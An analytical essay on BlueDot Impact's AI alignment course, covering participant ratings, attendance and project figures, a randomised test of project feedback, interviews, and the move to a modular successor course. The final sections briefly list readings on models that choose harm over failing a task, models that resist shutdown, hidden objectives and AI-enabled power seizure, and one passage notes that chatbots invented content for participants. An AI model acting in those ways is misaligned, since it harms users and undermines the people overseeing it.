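The equal numbers are weak evidence for that. If 50 beginners and 50 engineers take a course pitched halfway between them, the beginners will find it too hard and the engineers too easy, so the complaints will balance even though the course suits nobody. Material that is too hard may also do more damage than material that is too easy, since an engineer can skim a simple article, but a beginner who cannot follow a paper may have little to contribute to the discussion.

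Jones's other reasons for keeping a single course are much better. Very low ratings were rare, and other feedback described the course as accessible while still having depth. The core readings averaged 4.35, which would be unlikely if the course had served most participants badly. The March results therefore support keeping a single course because few people complained, even though the balance among the complaints is not good evidence for it.

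An overall balance can also hide some sessions that are too easy and others that are too hard. In June, participants who disliked the introductory video on robustness found it too basic, while those who complained about interpretability found it too hard. Comparing ratings from more and less experienced participants would have been a better test. BlueDot already considered experience when forming cohorts, so it was well placed to do this, but Jones reported no such comparison.

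The team mostly tried to serve both groups within one course. It added optional technical exercises, including some on RLHF and interpretability, for people who wanted more depth, and planned to correct reading times that were too short for the technical material. It also made the core interpretability readings easier. Another participant's notes, *Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability*, list BlueDot's new introduction before "Zoom In" and the two long technical papers. In the later BlueDot Impact list, both long papers are optional, and the core readings instead include an easier article on monosemanticity and the two pieces on whether interpretability research is likely to make AI safer.

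That is a reasonable trade-off for an introductory course, and it addresses BlueDot's complaint that "Zoom In" did not explain the point of the research. But the session loses some depth. If optional readings still attracted about 20 people or fewer, most participants would have finished the session without opening either of the papers behind the features they browsed.

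## Measuring the results and changing the course

Jones could see from the ratings which readings people liked, but BlueDot's larger aim for the course was to increase the number of people with the motivation, skills and context to have, as Jones put it, "more positive impact on the world's most important problems". Ideally, he would have measured that impact, but he saw two obstacles. Many graduates need further training before they can contribute much, so any effect appears slowly. And when a graduate does go on to useful work, it is hard to tell how much the course contributed.

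Jones used proxies instead. Besides the ratings, he looked at how many people of the same standard joined the course, how many kept attending, how many submitted a project, how good the projects were, and how well participants seemed to understand the material. The projects are probably the closest proxy for the real aim, because each is a small sample of the work BlueDot hoped participants would go on to do. BlueDot was also working on a more direct measure, but Jones did not describe it.

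### Attendance and projects

| | Early 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the final taught session | about 44% | 74% or 71% | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| High-quality share of submitted projects | – | 42% | 56% |
| Participants with a high-quality project | – | 15% | 28% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. In March, 0.36 × 0.42 gives about 15% of participants, and in June, 0.50 × 0.56 gives 28%.

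In July, Jones reported attendance for March as 74%, but in October he reported it as 71%, without explaining the difference. Attendance for June was lower than either figure, perhaps because the added robustness session required people to stay for another week.

Jones also compared the March alignment course with other online courses, where usually only 2–15% of people complete an eight-week course. This comparison is too favorable to BlueDot, which selected its participants and put them in groups that expected them every week. BlueDot's pandemics course from October 2023 is a fairer comparison. The March course still did better than that one, in which 62% attended the final taught session and 25% submitted a project.

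Attendance in March fell most when the projects began, from 74% at the last taught session to 54% at the first project session. By the final session it was 39%. Somewhat more people were still working than attended, since some met their facilitator one-on-one and others skipped sessions to spend more time on their projects. But almost two-thirds of participants never submitted anything.

### Why more people finished in June

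In March, BlueDot had moved participants into new cohorts for the project phase, which Jones called a mistake. Some people had to change their meeting time as well as their group. One facilitator said the original cohorts had formed a bond that would have kept people involved, and the new cohorts were much less engaged. BlueDot kept cohorts together on its next governance course, where the early results looked promising, and then did the same in June.

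BlueDot also gave participants much more help with their projects. In March, people had started asking about projects before the team had properly planned them. In June, participants had examples of good projects and templates for their proposal and write-up. They set goals and checked in on them during the sessions. BlueDot made it clearer that they should give each other feedback, and publicised the judging criteria earlier.

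BlueDot had already introduced small grants in March, typically £200, for costs such as computing power. The scheme even helped a participant who never applied. They had expected to spend thousands of pounds running open models, but worked out the cost because a grant was available and found it would be about £10.

Jones did not know which of the June changes had worked. BlueDot made them all at once, so no group had, for example, a stable cohort but no template. It had also changed its adverts and application questions since March, so the participants may have been different.

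Less committed people leaving earlier is unlikely to explain the June results on its own. Fewer people reached the end of the taught sessions in June, so those who remained may have been keener, which could explain why attendance fell less during the projects. But the 50% who submitted a project are a share of all participants, including those who had left, so earlier departures would not increase that figure.

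The increase in quality is harder to interpret because BlueDot also changed the judging. It had previously relied on its staff, people they knew and some facilitators. In June it advertised for judges and had applicants assess a sample project before accepting them. The new judges may have been more generous, and Jones did not report having them mark the March projects for comparison. But even if the high-quality share had stayed at 42%, the 50% submission rate would have raised the share of participants with a high-quality project from 15% to 21% (0.50 × 0.42). Nearly half of the improvement therefore comes from the larger number of submissions and does not depend on the new judges' standards.

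Participants still had complaints. Some thought 20 hours was too little for a substantial project, and many wanted more help with programming problems. Several had trouble finding the submission deadline.

### Testing project feedback

BlueDot tested one form of help separately. Its *Blog* lists Jones as the author of the October 2024 post about it, and of the September 2024 interview summary and proposal to split the course.

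The team had time to comment on only about half of the project proposals, so it randomly chose 41 to receive feedback and another 40 to receive none. Everyone still got feedback from their cohort and facilitator. The team's comments covered how to narrow the project and make it more original or useful. Judges later scored the finished projects from 1 to 5 for communication, relevance and research quality, with research quality counting double.

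BlueDot Impact found no statistically significant difference on any measure between projects with feedback and those without. Participants submitted 78% of the projects with feedback and 85% of those without. The high-quality shares were 49% and 60%, respectively. Projects with feedback scored slightly higher for communication (3.5 against 3.2) and slightly lower for research quality (2.9 against 3.2).

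Jones had expected at least a small benefit. He suggested that participants already got enough feedback from other people, or that beginners' projects depended more on time and skills than on the idea. Early criticism might also have discouraged some participants. He had not tested any of these explanations.

With only about 40 projects in each group, the test could have missed a useful effect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that feedback could plausibly have done anything from lowering the share of high-quality projects by more than 30 percentage points to raising it by about 10. It was still reasonable for BlueDot to stop giving feedback in this form, because it took a lot of staff time and showed no sign of helping. The result is also a useful check on the interviews, in which participants worried that they could not tell whether their ideas were good because nobody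 at BlueDot had commented on them.

### What participants remembered

Jones interviewed June participants in September, when they had finished the taught sessions. Their technical backgrounds varied, but all of them had stayed on the course. He had also invited several people who had dropped out, but none replied. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about why people left, and they probably make the course look better than it was.

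BlueDot Impact learned the most by asking people to explain RLHF, which they had studied about eight weeks earlier. Most gave an accurate but slightly vague explanation. They knew the basic idea and why RLHF can reward flattery or convincing mistakes. Some remembered the process by thinking back to a diagram from the course.

Few could explain how the feedback gets into the model. Jones wanted an explanation to mention the second model, which learns to predict scores calculated from people's comparisons, and the penalty that developers usually add to keep training from changing the original model too much.

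The vague version is enough to follow most discussions of AI safety, but not to do research on RLHF. Someone who leaves out the second model, for example, will find it hard to explain how an AI could learn to exploit errors in the predicted scores. One policy analyst did say the course had helped them in a field full of misinformation. Jones reported no earlier test of the same people, so it is unclear whether they forgot the details or never learned them.

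The interviews also showed that most people asked a chatbot to explain difficult papers more simply, and some discovered only in the discussion that the chatbot had made things up. Interviewees found facilitators more useful than other participants for clearing up technical confusion.

Participants disagreed about what the course should cover. Some wanted less theory and more experimental work, such as interpretability. One wanted more theory, including a week on agent foundations and singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn. As many participants thought the course spent too much time on near-term risks as thought it spent too much on long-term risks. BlueDot did not say how many people it interviewed, so it is unclear from these answers what most participants wanted.

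### Jones's own verdict

Jones used the interviews, projects and conversations with facilitators to judge the June course on motivation, skills and context. He thought it did an "okay, but not excellent" job on motivation, mainly because of the problems with session 2.

Jones cared about critical thinking, clear writing and research taste, which is the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. Hiring managers often told BlueDot that applicants lacked these skills. Jones thought the discussions helped with critical thinking only indirectly, and that participants' writing was better than in March, but "not by a lot". The proposal template had improved their research taste, though for most people only from poor to okay. BlueDot considered admitting only people who already had all three skills, but few applicants did.

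This is a much smaller improvement than the project results suggest. If the share of high-quality projects rose from 42% to 56% while participants' writing barely improved, the templates, the published criteria or the new judges may account for much of the increase.

Jones was happiest with participants' knowledge of the field, which he called "context." He said they picked this up "very well" and that most of those interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. His assessment seems a little generous given how few could explain the steps of RLHF, but it is fair for a course meant to give an overview.

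### The proposal to split the course

In mid-September, BlueDot Impact published Jones's proposal to break the course into parts. At the time, the alignment course had about four weeks of introduction, four of core material and five of projects. BlueDot's governance course had a similar introduction and project phase, so the two courses shared almost two-thirds of their structure. People who took both complained about the repetition, and staff had to revise similar sessions twice. Jones thought of the split while designing a course on AI regulation, when he realised he was rewriting the introduction again.

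He also thought the format put people off. They might wait three months for the next course to start and then had to commit to about three more months. Of the people who reached the application form from a LinkedIn advert, only about half applied. Illness or work was also more likely to interfere with a longer course.

Jones suggested a self-paced introduction of five sessions that anyone could start at any time without applying. One session would cover AI's risks, including how AI might threaten humanity's existence, which session 2 had often failed to get across. Participants could then apply for a short core course on alignment or governance. Projects would become a separate course, perhaps with alternatives such as a hackathon or an intensive week of writing.

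The main risk with separate projects was that fewer people would go on to do one. Jones hoped that those who did would be more committed, but called his claims about the benefits "highly speculative". He was more confident about splitting off the introduction, though he worried that it might bring in more students than BlueDot could handle or make its certificates less valuable.

A more basic weakness of the self-paced introduction was that it had no cohort. Participants said their cohort kept them going, and Jones had pointed out how few people finish ordinary online courses. He accepted that something would be lost without discussions, but thought the format would let many more people start. That could be worthwhile even with a low completion rate, if enough of them went on to a core course.

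A separate project course would also make the results harder to compare. Completion would probably rise simply because only people who wanted to do a project would sign up. To find out whether the split helped, BlueDot would need to count how many people who began the introduction finished a project.

### What BlueDot adopted

BlueDot tried a version of the split within three months. BlueDot Impact's *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* advertised an introduction for 2–6 December 2024, with almost the same name as the one Jones had proposed. However, the course had facilitated discussions instead of being self-paced, and according to BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI*, people had to apply for one of only 20 places at a time.

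A five-day alignment course, BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, followed the next week. It required the introduction or equivalent knowledge, took about 15 hours and awarded a certificate without requiring a project. In *Fast-track your path to technical AI safety research*, Erwan, posting as Dewi (2024), described the format as an experiment that BlueDot might not repeat. BlueDot did repeat it, and the final round was in February 2025. In a separate five-day course, BlueDot Impact's *Writing Intensive*, people turned what they had learned into an article.

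The longer alignment course had not yet changed in this way. Jones was still offering prizes for the October 2024 iteration's own project phase in December (*October 2024 AI Alignment project prize categories*, 2024).

In 2025, BlueDot announced plans for a much larger redesign, with a two-hour introduction open to everyone, four foundational courses and a set of advanced ones. The plan resembles Jones's modular structure, but BlueDot gave other reasons for it. After seeing OpenAI's o3 model, the team had concluded that AI was advancing faster than BlueDot's courses allowed for, and had then interviewed more than 50 experts. BlueDot mentioned Jones in the announcement only as a former specialist, so there is no good basis for crediting him with the new courses.

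The team based the plan on defence in depth, which means using several independent protections so that if one fails, others still work. For AI, these range from stopping people training dangerous models to helping society withstand an attack. One of the four foundational courses, Technical AI Safety, covers much of the same material as the 2024 alignment course.

### The successor course

By late 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* described a 30-hour course that people could take over six days or six weeks. Participants still did the reading before small discussions led by an expert. The table compares the course's 2026 outline, taken from BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* and the pages for the later units, with the 2024 syllabus. The times cover only core readings and videos.

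| 2024 alignment course | Technical AI Safety, 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI and the years ahead | No matching unit; BlueDot recommends a separate course, AGI Strategy, first |
| What is AI alignment? | Opening unit on the technical challenge with AI |
| RLHF and AI feedback (2 h 20 min) | Part of a unit on training safer models (35 min) |
| Scalable oversight (1 h 40 min) | One of three readings on further techniques in the same unit (25 min for all three) |
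| Robustness, unlearning and control (1 h 40 min) | Control, filters and jailbreak defences, in a unit on minimising harm (50 min) |
| Mechanistic interpretability (2 h) | How AI "thinks" (35 min) and interpretability in practice (1 h) |
| Technical governance | Evaluations and companies' safety testing; a separate course covers governance |
| Contributing to the field | Final unit on choosing a focus and writing a one-page plan |
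| Projects | Separate project course |

RLHF and scalable oversight lost the most time. Together they had four hours of core reading in 2024. In the successor course, they share a unit with material on filtering training data, and the middle of the course is no longer built around them. The core reading on BlueDot Impact's RLHF list is now a video and two short explanations. This is easier for beginners, but people who do only the core reading will see less of the evidence.

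The course now gives much more space to evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. BlueDot Impact's core readings include one on models that choose harm over failing at a task, and another on whether models that resist being shut down are trying to preserve themselves or have simply received ambiguous instructions. Participants also study how one company tests its models. A participant's summary of the 2025 version, *Technical AI Safety*, already lists evaluations and deception among the main topics.

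Interpretability now has two parts, as several June participants had wanted, though it has slightly less core reading in total. The first part still includes an introduction and a critical article. The second is about using the methods, with readings on monitoring a model's written reasoning and finding a model's hidden objectives. BlueDot Impact also assigns a reading on model organisms of misalignment, which the 2024 course left out.

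Control, which Jones had considered dropping, has also become more prominent. In the successor course, participants read about how to use dangerous AI safely before they study filters and defences against jailbreaks. None of these readings is about unlearning, and agent foundations still has no unit of its own.

The course is also more explicit about catastrophe. BlueDot Impact's readings on defences cover how AI could help a small group seize power, cause pandemics or bring down critical infrastructure. They also cover gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of what society needs them for. The 2024 course centred on the much narrower problem of getting a model to do what its developers intend.

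Projects have moved to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, where people have 25 hours for a project and meet weekly with an expert and about eight peers. Applicants usually need to be comfortable with programming, but those who aren't can do a written project. The expert can help with a faulty approach, which is closer to the technical support that June participants asked for than comments on a proposal are. BlueDot gives priority to graduates of the technical course, but they have to apply again.
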